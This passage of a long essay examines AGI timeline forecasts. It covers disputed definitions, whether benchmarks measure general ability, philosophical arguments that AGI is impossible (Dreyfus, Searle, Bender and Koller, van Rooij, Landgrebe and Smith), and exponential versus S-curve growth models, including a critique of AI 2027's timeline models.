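| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines better and cheaper than people in every occupation | 2116 |

Definitions can't explain the whole spread. The AI Futures Project requires AI to match the top experts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a lower standard, professionals at the 90th percentile, yet the panel's date is more than twenty years later. The panel's cost limit may account for a little of this, and METR's assessment of Anthropic came out after the panel had answered. But most of the gap probably reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about forecasts in general, that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data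 often disagree widely.

How much the vagueness matters also depends on the pace of progress. If AI met Legg's definition in 2027 and the AI Futures Project's in 2029, few legislators would care which was really AGI. But if the milestones came thirty years apart, a law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would be almost useless.

### Do the tests measure general ability?

Even if everyone accepted one definition of AGI, forecasters would need a test for it, and a test may not measure what its makers say it measures. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is "what the tests test". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read him as worrying that psychologists had set aside most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part they could score.

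Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that a vague goal makes bad measurement worse. If researchers don't say which ability a benchmark is meant to measure, they can present almost any high score as progress toward AGI, and no result can prove them wrong. The paper also lists more ordinary faults: models may have seen the answers during training, developers tune their models to popular tests, and benchmarks that look broad are often collections of narrow tasks that don't match what users need.

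A narrow test can indicate a person's wider ability because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. An employer can reasonably guess that someone who writes excellent software can also follow instructions and notice an obvious mistake. The same guess about an AI system needs separate evidence. For instance, Epoch AI found that the two models at the top of its benchmark index fell short of the standard it expects of employees.

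Time horizons have this problem too. In March 2025, the best model METR had tested had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. A year earlier, workers in the study by Mertens and colleagues were already accepting more than half of what models produced on 90-minute tasks. Both results can be correct, because finishing a programming task well enough to pass an automatic check is different from writing something that an experienced colleague finds just about adequate. So "the length of task AI can do" isn't a single quantity, and a forecaster who picks a threshold on METR's scale has to explain why that scale is the right one.

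### Replacing the word with milestones

Many forecasters accept much of this criticism and reply that they can make predictions without the term "AGI". Cotra predicted a time horizon, and the AI Futures Project predicts the arrival of an automated coder. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments revisit their plans once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

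Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues consider the related reply that researchers should keep AGI as their goal and define it better. They admit that they can't rule out success. But they object that "intelligence" and "generality" carry so many hopes and fears that people will read utopia or disaster into even a careful definition, and that a single grand goal leaves less room for other worthwhile ones. These are reasons not to organize a field around AGI, but they hardly affect a forecast that never mentions it. The paper's first recommendation is that researchers state their goals in highly specific terms, as a forecaster with a good milestone does.

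Milestones are useful because people can check forecasts of them without defining intelligence. In 2022 the researchers surveyed by Grace's team did not expect AI to be able to write simple Python code until about 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, it could do so by 2024 at the latest, and perhaps in 2023. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate.

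Someone still has to judge whether AI has reached a milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids arguments over its detailed definition by asking whether most of its panelists will agree that AGI exists. That gives a clear answer, but it makes the forecast partly a prediction of experts' opinions. Depending on how skeptical or enthusiastic the panelists are, they could reject a system that met every condition or accept one that didn't.

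Dating a milestone also doesn't answer the question most people have when they ask about AGI. A parent who asks when AGI will arrive may want to know whether her son should train as an accountant. She can't learn this from the date of an automated coder unless someone can show how automating coding relates to automating accounting. Using milestones therefore moves the difficulty from the first premise, which specifies the target, to the fifth, which connects the measure to the target. This is an improvement because researchers can collect evidence about that connection.

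The people who choose the milestones decide which connections get studied. METR concentrates on software partly because software tasks can be scored automatically, and the AI Futures Project concentrates on AI research because its members expect automated research to speed up everything else. These choices are sensible for someone worried about runaway progress. A hospital deciding how many nurses to train would choose different milestones, and it has far less evidence to go on.

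Choosing a milestone can also affect what it measures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research showing that once organizations build their work around a common standard, people come to take it for granted. If AI companies train their models mainly on the kinds of tasks in well-known tests, the models may improve much faster at those tasks than at others. A forecast of the milestone could then be accurate to the month but a poor guide to when AI will be able to do a nurse's job.

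## Can philosophy show that AGI is impossible or far off?

A proof that machines cannot be generally intelligent would settle the dispute about dates, regardless of the forecasters' hopes or funding. Several philosophers and scientists have tried to give one, or at least to show that current methods must fall short of general intelligence. Their arguments are about machines rather than the people who believe in AGI. An argument that bears on forecasts should imply that some kind of machine will fail at something, and readers can test that against the long record, by December 2026, of what machines could and couldn't do.

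### Dreyfus's case against the digital computer

Hubert Dreyfus, then a philosopher at MIT, started the longest of these disputes with *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He wrote it for the RAND Corporation, partly in answer to Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would be chess champion within ten years. Simon had also expected a computer to prove an important new theorem in that time.

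Dreyfus began by checking claims about what AI programs had achieved. One reviewer had praised a program for finding a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof concerned the angles of an isosceles triangle and that Pappus had announced it around 300 AD. Simon's own chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. This part of the paper doesn't depend on philosophy, and it holds up well.

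Dreyfus then argued that people handle information in ways that no digital computer can. He relied on three problems:

- **Relevance.** Someone betting on a horse looks at its age, jockey and past results, but may also notice that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. A program that checked every fact that might matter would never finish. If it ignored some of them, it would sometimes do worse than a sensible person.
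- **Goals.** A program has to know which facts and steps are essential to a problem. A second program could work this out, but it would need a third to tell it what was essential to that task, and so on. People avoid the regress by starting from a vague dissatisfaction and discovering what they want as they go.
- **Context.** The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and theirs depend on it. A program that must settle each meaning before it can settle any other goes around in a circle.

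From these problems he worked out which activities computers could take over:

| Activity | Examples | Verdict in 1965 | What digital computers have done since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Memory games, word-by-word dictionaries | Programmable | Routine |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, simple logic | Programmable | Solved checkers completely in 2007 |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder mathematics | Programmable only to a small extent | Beat the best human players of chess and go, and proved famous conjectures |
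| Non-formal | Riddles, translation, recognizing varied patterns | "Totally intractable" | Translate, recognize faces and hold conversations |

The last two verdicts were wrong. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides on the paper, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks already outperformed people in three of the four fields where Dreyfus had seen stagnation. The exception was problem solving, where AI has since advanced a great deal.

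### Papert's reply and the chess match

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, identified the weakness in the argument long before most of these successes. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), he complained that Dreyfus concluded that every procedure would fail whenever he saw that one would. Papert also objected that Dreyfus held machines to a superhuman standard, since people at the races overlook important facts too.

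Papert's other main complaint was that Dreyfus ignored quantities. He joked that Dreyfus's theory took account of no number between "twenty" and "enormous". A chess position allows about 30 legal moves on average and a checkers position about 7. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in checkers. Chess needs roughly 6,000 times as much work, but faster computers and better ways of skipping bad moves can close that gap. Dreyfus had treated it as a difference in kind.

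While another of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game alongside his remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction, and his wording supports him.

Papert responded with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant advance, then Dreyfus's way of judging that the limit was near had failed. If it wasn't significant because it couldn't beat the world champion, then the limit might lie above ordinary human play, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people were not deluding themselves. Papert added that knowing a limit exists doesn't help researchers unless someone can say where it is, which is also true for forecasters.

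Computers still missed Simon's deadline for a chess champion, so Dreyfus was right to distrust the date, though he underestimated what digital computers could eventually do.

### What Dreyfus got right

Dreyfus was also right about rule-based AI. Researchers spent much of the 1970s and 1980s trying to write down common sense as explicit rules, and by the early 1990s most had stopped believing that people think mainly by following such rules. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrast the rule-based school, which modeled intelligence on problem solving and used logic, with one that modeled it on learning and used statistics. The second school produced today's neural networks. The brothers had defended its approach in 1988, as Chauvet recounts in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018).

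In 1965 Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who wondered whether engineers could design a computer that naturally worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A neural network fits that description fairly well, but it runs on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus had already granted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system that processes information, but he set the point aside because nobody knew the equations of the brain, and solving them would take far too long.

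Training a network avoids the first obstacle because nobody has to write down equations for the brain. Training adjusts the network's numbers step by step until its outputs fit the examples. Language models also show how a digital machine can escape the circle of word and context. Most of them are transformers, a type of network that starts with a rough representation of every word and revises each one in light of the others, layer by layer, so no word has to be settled before the rest.

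Dreyfus's record suggests that philosophical criticism of a forecast can show that an AI method rests on a false assumption, which is a good reason to expect a delay. But it can't rule out methods that nobody has invented yet, so it can't establish how long the delay will last.

Chauvet proposes that these disputes follow a thirty-year cycle, with early success, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulty recurring in 1958, 1988 and 2018. But he misdates Dreyfus's paper, which appeared in 1965 rather than 1958, so the first gap is only 23 years. The 2018 criticism was also followed by the fastest progress in the field's history. Even if the two intervals matched, they would be too few to establish a cycle.

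### Bodies and caring

In his later books, Dreyfus gave more weight to the body. A skilled driver responds to the road without consulting rules, and Dreyfus thought this ability to respond to a situation depends on having a body, needs and a culture. If he was right, a machine with none of these should lack common sense.

That prediction has failed for conversation. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes an earlier "cease-fire" between minds and machines, in which chess was conceded to computers but open-ended conversation was still reserved for people. Transformers ended that arrangement. *Transforming Agency* considered it too early to judge robots that use the new models, and Dreyfus's argument is most likely to hold for physical skill. Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers at an adult level, but very hard to give them the perception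 and mobility of a one-year-old. The argument therefore matters more for forecasts whose definition of AGI includes physical work such as plumbing than for those that cover only office work.

Some of Dreyfus's successors have changed the objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) grants that deep learning avoids the limits of explicit rules and captures context. It objects that a transformer calculates which words are relevant, by multiplying and adding lists of numbers, "rather than *caring*" about them. This may be an important difference between people and machines, but it has no bearing on when machines will acquire particular abilities, because two systems that gave the same answers would have the same abilities even if only one cared.

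A related argument does concern behavior. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models invent falsehoods because of their basic structure, which simulates relations between words without any grounding in the world. If so, companies can't eliminate these errors without changing the design, but they might still make them rare, and people also make things up. To affect a forecast, the argument would have to establish a minimum error rate and show that it is too high for the work in question.

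### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument also sets no limit on how well a machine can perform. Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a huge English instruction book. People slide notes in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes, copies out whatever the book tells him to, and slides the result back. The people outside assume a Chinese speaker wrote the replies, but he has no idea what any of the notes mean. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

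The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the book, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers disagree about who is right.

Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room performs perfectly, so a forecaster doesn't need to decide whether he is right. If he is, a machine could do every job in the economy without understanding any of them. The argument gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a task. It would matter to someone deciding whether such a machine has a mind, or to a forecaster whose definition of AGI requires one. In 1968, Papert had already warned how easily people slide from asking what machines can do to asking what their inner experience would be like.

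### The octopus

Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller gave a similar argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), but theirs predicts a failure. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen anything on land taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

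The octopus gets by at small talk. Then the islander reports that a bear is attacking, and asks how to use some sticks for defense. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects words to something outside language, such as objects and people's intentions.
2. A model trained only on text sees words and nothing else.
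3. Therefore it can't learn what they mean.
4. So it will fail when a good answer depends on the world and not just on resemblance to earlier text.

The third line, like Searle's conclusion, is about understanding. The fourth is about behavior, and Bender and Koller tested it on GPT-2, a model from 2019. GPT-2 gave useless advice about the bear and couldn't complete "Three plus five equals". They thought no model trained purely on text could do this sum. But GPT-3, released the same year as their paper and trained only on text, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Current models also give sensible advice about bears.

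Newer models learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as from text, as Bender and Koller's defenders can point out. This makes the argument less relevant to forecasts, because no company has to limit itself to text. Whether text alone contains enough information about the world is also an empirical question. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, rejects Bender and Koller's view partly for this reason. He thinks the history of physics is relevant evidence on whether a machine with suitable starting assumptions could learn to predict physical processes.

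Bender and Koller also questioned whether AI researchers' rapid progress was in the right direction, a doubt that doesn't depend on their octopus thought experiment. The same doubt applies to any forecast that treats better scores as progress toward AGI.

### Knowledge that comes from living among people

Harry Collins, a British sociologist, gives society the role that Dreyfus gave the body. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he argued that language belongs to communities, and that people become fluent by living in them. After spending years among gravitational-wave physicists himself, he answered a set of technical questions about their field. Most of the physicists who compared his answers with a fellow physicist's couldn't tell which person was the expert.

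Collins concluded that no computer would be fluent in a human language, or pass a demanding version of the Turing test, until it was fully part of human society. He didn't think gradual improvement of existing techniques would make a computer part of society in this way. His prediction about fluency has failed, because language models write fluently without having been raised in human society.

His theory of where knowledge is found has held up better than his prediction. Models became fluent by absorbing an enormous written record of social life, roughly as someone who locates knowledge in communities might expect. On his theory, they should be weakest where knowledge is local, recent or unwritten. For example, a good employee knows which customer needs a phone call instead of an email, and may never have written it down. METR's time horizons largely leave out this problem because they are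 based on tasks that suit newcomers.

That is a reason to expect AI to take longer to do real jobs than to pass tests. It isn't a permanent barrier, since a company could let an AI system sit in on its meetings for a year.

### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) use a mathematical proof to argue that nobody can create human-like AI in a realistic amount of time by having a system learn from data. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they allow that such AI is possible in principle.

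They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has far better conditions than any real company. She has unlimited access to flawless records of how people behave in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that don't exist yet. Her program only has to do noticeably better than chance at choosing a response that a person might give. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses to a situation qualify, a random choice would be right 1% of the time. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

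The proof shows that even this is too hard:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method that reached her goal.
2. Consider a different problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies examples that each consist of a string of zeros and ones and a label. Either some small, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no small program does appreciably better than a coin flip. The task is to find out which.
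3. Give these examples to Dr. Ingenia's method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behavior.
4. Test the program it produces on new examples. If it clearly beats a coin flip, the labels are predictable. If it doesn't, even after many attempts, they almost certainly aren't.
5. Dr. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows explosively as the strings get longer.
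6. So Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. If they are right, every forecast of human-like AI before 2030 is almost certainly wrong.

Guerzhoy found the mistake in the third step. The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from almost any source, including one designed to be impossible to learn, whereas human behavior comes from a particular source with a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, make moves that the rules allow. A method could learn human behavior well and still fail on arbitrary strings, so it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

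He also shows that the same argument would rule out things machines have already learned to do. The proof works just as well if "human behavior" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs, yet a neural network learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

One might try to repair the argument by finding some part of human behavior that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no machine can learn to predict a properly encrypted message without the key. But people can't do that either, so AI wouldn't need this ability to match us. Guerzhoy thinks a repair would have to describe human behavior mathematically and also account for the starting assumptions built into a learning system, which can make an otherwise hopeless search manageable.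 Children, for example, learn to behave like people, presumably because evolution gave them brains that suit the task. Guerzhoy notes that he hasn't proved that machines can do the same.

Another difficulty is that chatbots seem to meet the theorem's low standard. Almost every possible string of letters is gibberish, so a random reply is practically never appropriate, yet chatbots reply appropriately most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless maintain that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's standard. They can say that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, but then Papert's complaint about missing numbers applies again, because they need to show that ordinary human life is complex enough for the explosion to matter.

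Their expectation that strict tests will reveal differences between AI and people has held up better. The University of Amsterdam's *an 8 year old defeats ai* (2025) describes research by Claire Stevenson and colleagues on simple analogies, such as seeing how one string of letters changes into another and applying the same change to a new string. Children could transfer what they knew to unfamiliar symbols, while the language models struggled. Newer models may do better. In any case, a program can match a person's abilities without behaving like a person. The best chess programs, for example, beat people while playing quite unlike them.

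### Can anyone model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They don't appeal to a soul, and they describe their position as strict materialism. Their argument, which they first made at book length, goes roughly like this:

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, a living organism in a changing natural and social environment.
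3. Such systems are non-ergodic, so their past is not a fair sample of their future.
4. Machine learning is reliable only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.
5. Therefore nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence.

They illustrate the third line with a gamble. Each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player has about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each multiplies the money by 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who began with $100 have about $13,150 on average, because a few win enormous amounts, while the typical player has 52 cents. In an ergodic process, the average over many players would match one player's average over a long time, but in this gamble the group average is a very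 poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

The weak point is the step from the fourth line to the fifth. If the future differs from the training data, good past performance doesn't *guarantee* good future performance, but this doesn't show that good future performance is impossible. People also learn from limited experience and act in a changing world without a guarantee, and they often manage well enough.

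Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer the argument that AGI must be possible because a computer could simulate a brain. Such a simulation would need the starting state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. But AI companies aren't trying to simulate brains. Dreyfus made much the same point in 1965 about the lack of equations for the brain, and engineers made progress by training networks instead of solving those equations. In an earlier paper, Landgrebe and Smith also argued that AI models couldn't cope with the shifting contexts and intentions of a conversation, but chatbots now handle these fairly well.

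Their other criticism concerns benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that *AI 2027* had used for one of its predictions. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which was designed to keep answers out of the training data, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with over 70% on the older test.

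Memorized solutions make a score too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct code, which makes it too low. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test also has longer and harder problems, and they describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. Their evidence gives good reason to distrust particular scores, but it doesn't show that the models lack the underlying abilities.

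### Problems with no answer to copy

Memorized answers can't explain how AI could find a proof that nobody had found before. In November 2026 AI produced two such proofs. One was of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The other was of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on most random inputs. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found this proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof-checking program Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had worked through it.

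These results count against the idea that machines can't surpass the people they learn from. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, defended a careful version of this idea in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He argued that some tasks have no clear measure of success. In diagnosing a persistent cough, for example, much depends on the patient, and nobody may ever learn whether the diagnosis was right. AI has to learn such tasks by copying human decisions, so he expected it to do no better than the people it copied. Partly for this reason, he estimated that AI would raise total productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years.

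Even a model that only copies people can sometimes outperform them. If nine doctors each diagnose correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. A model that learned from all nine and gave their most common answer would be more accurate than any of them. This fails when the doctors make the same mistakes, as people with the same training often do, so Acemoglu's ceiling may still hold for some tasks.

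In mathematics, AI can exceed its human teachers in another way, because a computer can check a proof. A system can try thousands of ideas, keep what works and learn from it, without a human example to copy. The program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human at go by playing against itself. The proofs refute the general claim that AI can't exceed its teachers, but not Acemoglu's narrower claim, which was never about tasks like these.

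Farrell, the political scientist who compared AI's believers to alchemists, wrote *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They compared large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know. They considered this more accurate than thinking of the models as intelligent agents.

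That is mainly a claim about what the models are, and it sets no limit on what they can do. But Gopnik has also argued that models are better at passing on knowledge than at discovering it. In an experiment she ran with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy, young children and the language models of 2023 had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The children chose a round-bottomed teapot over a ruler more reliably than the models did. A library can't contain a proof that nobody has written, so the proofs of 2026 show that AI can now do more than pass on knowledge, though not that it can do so in every field.

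Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task, which suggests that AI can't yet do this work as well as its staff should. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

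Some of this fits Dreyfus's view that digital computers could never separate the essential from the inessential, and they still do this badly. Acemoglu's argument also fits, because no program can quickly check whether a research report has found the right point. So does Collins's, since Epoch's staff know things about their work that they have probably never written down.

But a score of 82% looks more like a shortfall than a fundamental limit. The claims that digital computers can't translate, that models trained on text can't add, and that machines outside society can't be fluent have all been refuted. Neither the proof about Dr. Ingenia nor the argument from non-ergodic systems establishes its conclusion, though either conclusion could still be true. Searle's argument and the complaint that machines don't care aren't about what machines can do. That leaves a narrower expectation, that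 AI will improve more slowly where nobody can check the answer and much of the knowledge is unwritten.

This expectation challenges the premise that success on a measure carries over to the target. It should make forecasts based on METR's chart somewhat later, but it doesn't show by how much. Epoch could help find out by giving the same tasks to next year's models. If their scores on checkable problems keep rising while their research reports stay at 82%, the case for a long delay will be much stronger.

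## Do timeline disputes come down to rival views of history?

Two people can agree about everything AI does today and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they have different views of how technology develops. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that most disputes over AI's future are of this kind. In their view, the two sides have different philosophies of technological change, so knowing more about the technology won't settle these disputes.

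If they are right about AGI dates, the assumption that the trend will continue depends on a theory of history, and METR's chart provides little evidence for it. But they are writing about long-term change and whether AGI will transform society, while many current forecasts look only one to three years ahead.

### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to change society profoundly "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". Each camp has a strong and a weak version:

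| Position | Main claim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong transformationalist | A radical transformation is inevitable | Vernor Vinge, Ray Kurzweil |
| Weak transformationalist | It is likely, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible | Nick Bostrom |
| Weak skeptic | Forecasters can model long-run trends, but growth will slow down | Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster |
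| Strong skeptic | Nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead | The philosopher Margaret Boden, Daron Acemoglu |

A strong skeptic declines to give any date for AGI, even one later than Kurzweil's. Her view is a reason to be very unsure of the date, but not a reason to expect AGI late.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and science can't prove any of the answers:

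1. Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they know if they had?
2. What time frame suits predictions about technology?
3. Will technological growth accelerate, hold steady or stall?

They picture the third question as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold them back. As evidence of the bottlenecks, they cite research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. Progress can still hold steady if research effort doubles in the same period, so much depends on whether AI can supply the extra effort. That is partly a technical question. METR has begun to study it at Anthropic but has no decisive evidence so far, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

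Fisher and Severini say that the strongest transformationalists rely on something like faith in technology. This criticism, like the Bringsjords' charge of fideism, doesn't apply to forecasters who give probabilities. Shane Legg, for example, gives probabilities and belongs with the weak transformationalists.

Fisher and Severini also argue that surveys can hide the assumptions of the strong version. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments for an early date and turned to surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini think many of those experts had absorbed the idea of the Singularity, so Bostrom brought it back in a form that looked like neutral social science. That is plausible for respondents from AGI conferences. But the same paper quotes Ben Goertzel's 2007 observation that the "vast majority" of AI researchers remained deeply skeptical of Kurzweil's kind of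 optimism. The surveys came only about five years later, so Singularitarian thinking probably had not spread through the whole field. Asking survey respondents for their reasons as well as their dates could test this.

### Exponentials and S-curves

The dispute between Kurzweil and Modis is the clearest case of two people reading the same history differently. Modis's research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he thinks a new one always takes over, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang and projects it forward to a Singularity in the mid-2040s.

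Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, replies that natural growth always follows an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what it has left to achieve. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as the grass runs out. The two formulas are:

exponential: *E*(*t*) = *M* · *e*^(*α*(*t* − *t*₀))

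logistic: *X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling of the logistic curve, *t*₀ is the time when it reaches half that ceiling, and *α* sets how steeply it rises. When the logistic curve has reached a share *p* of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) of the logistic value. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is about 1%, at 10% it is about 11%, and at 50% the exponential is twice as high.

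Early data therefore can't settle which curve a process is following, although the answer can matter a lot. Suppose METR's time horizons follow a logistic curve, and the 40-hour horizon of November 2026 is 1% of the ceiling. The ceiling is then 4,000 hours, and AI reaches year-long projects (2,000 hours) in about 24 months, compared with 20 months on an exponential. If 40 hours is instead 10% of the ceiling, the horizon levels off at 400 hours and AI never reaches year-long projects. Yet up to now the two logistic curves would differ by only about 10%. No one could detect that difference in METR's data, since ErnestScribbler found that merely counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

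Modis acknowledges the problem and estimates that when a curve is only about a quarter complete, the calculated ceiling can be wrong by up to 75% in either direction. The result also depends on the period chosen. His curve for world population since 1900 is already flattening, but his curve for the past 2,000 years is less than a quarter complete and keeps rising until about 2700.

His own forecasts have had mixed results. Using data up to 1988, when some people feared that AIDS would spread without limit, he predicted that it would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths, and the figures for the next decade matched his prediction. In 2005 he predicted that internet use in the United States would stop at about 72% of the population. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, it was about 92% and still rising, though they note that he had offered the 72% figure as notional. Internet use at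 least has a known upper limit of 100%, and nobody knows of a similar limit for AI.

Kurzweil replied to Modis that they disagree only about how long the S-curves take to level off. Modis responded that a series of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Even if Modis is right, his argument doesn't establish whether the larger curve levels off in 2027 or 2127.

His comparison with rabbits also fits time horizons poorly, because a horizon isn't a population that uses up a resource. In the statistical model Fithian used, equal gains in an AI system's ability multiply task length by roughly the same factor over most of the range, so steady improvement appears as exponential growth in hours. That growth could still stop, but probably because of a shortage of money, chips or ideas rather than a general law of growth.

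### A curve that decides the date

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, shows how much the choice of curve can matter in a forecast. AI 2027's simpler timeline model predicted when time horizons would be long enough for a "superhuman coder". It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with 4.5 months to the first doubling. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

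On that curve, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. Any number of them takes less than 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. titotal pointed out that this happens whatever the starting point. A horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings short of 15 minutes. Ordinary exponential growth would need more than 13 extra years to complete those doublings, but the superexponential curve still reaches infinity after 45 months.

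A Reddit user tried this in the full model. The most likely date for the superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035, presumably because the model also gave weight to slower curves.

titotal then fitted two different superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The data couldn't choose between them, so the forecasters' choice of curve largely determined their date.

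The group's preferred model had a similar problem. It fitted an S-curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and the curve needed a ceiling. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data, it was barely above what AI had already achieved. The forecasters had instead assumed a ceiling a third higher than their estimate of the best human score. Their simulation then used their own estimated dates instead of those from the fitted curve.

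Eli Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 reward for finding mistakes and promised corrections, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They had a good answer on RE-Bench, where known solutions already scored twice as high as the ceiling that titotal's fit produced. Knowing the test therefore let them rule out that ceiling, which they could not have done from the curve alone.

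They offered less support for the superexponential curve. Lifland conceded that the exact choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but argued that some acceleration was plausible because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. titotal had doubted a similar claim about shorter tasks, since an amateur can get through a week's work by following tutorials but a year-long project takes experience. Neither had measurements of tasks that long. Lifland added that without the built-in acceleration, his model still gave a more than 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027.

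*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model has to match past data. That supports Fisher and Severini to some extent, because the two sides were looking at the same chart. But they were arguing about the next few years, so they didn't have to wait long for more data.

### When the answer arrives soon

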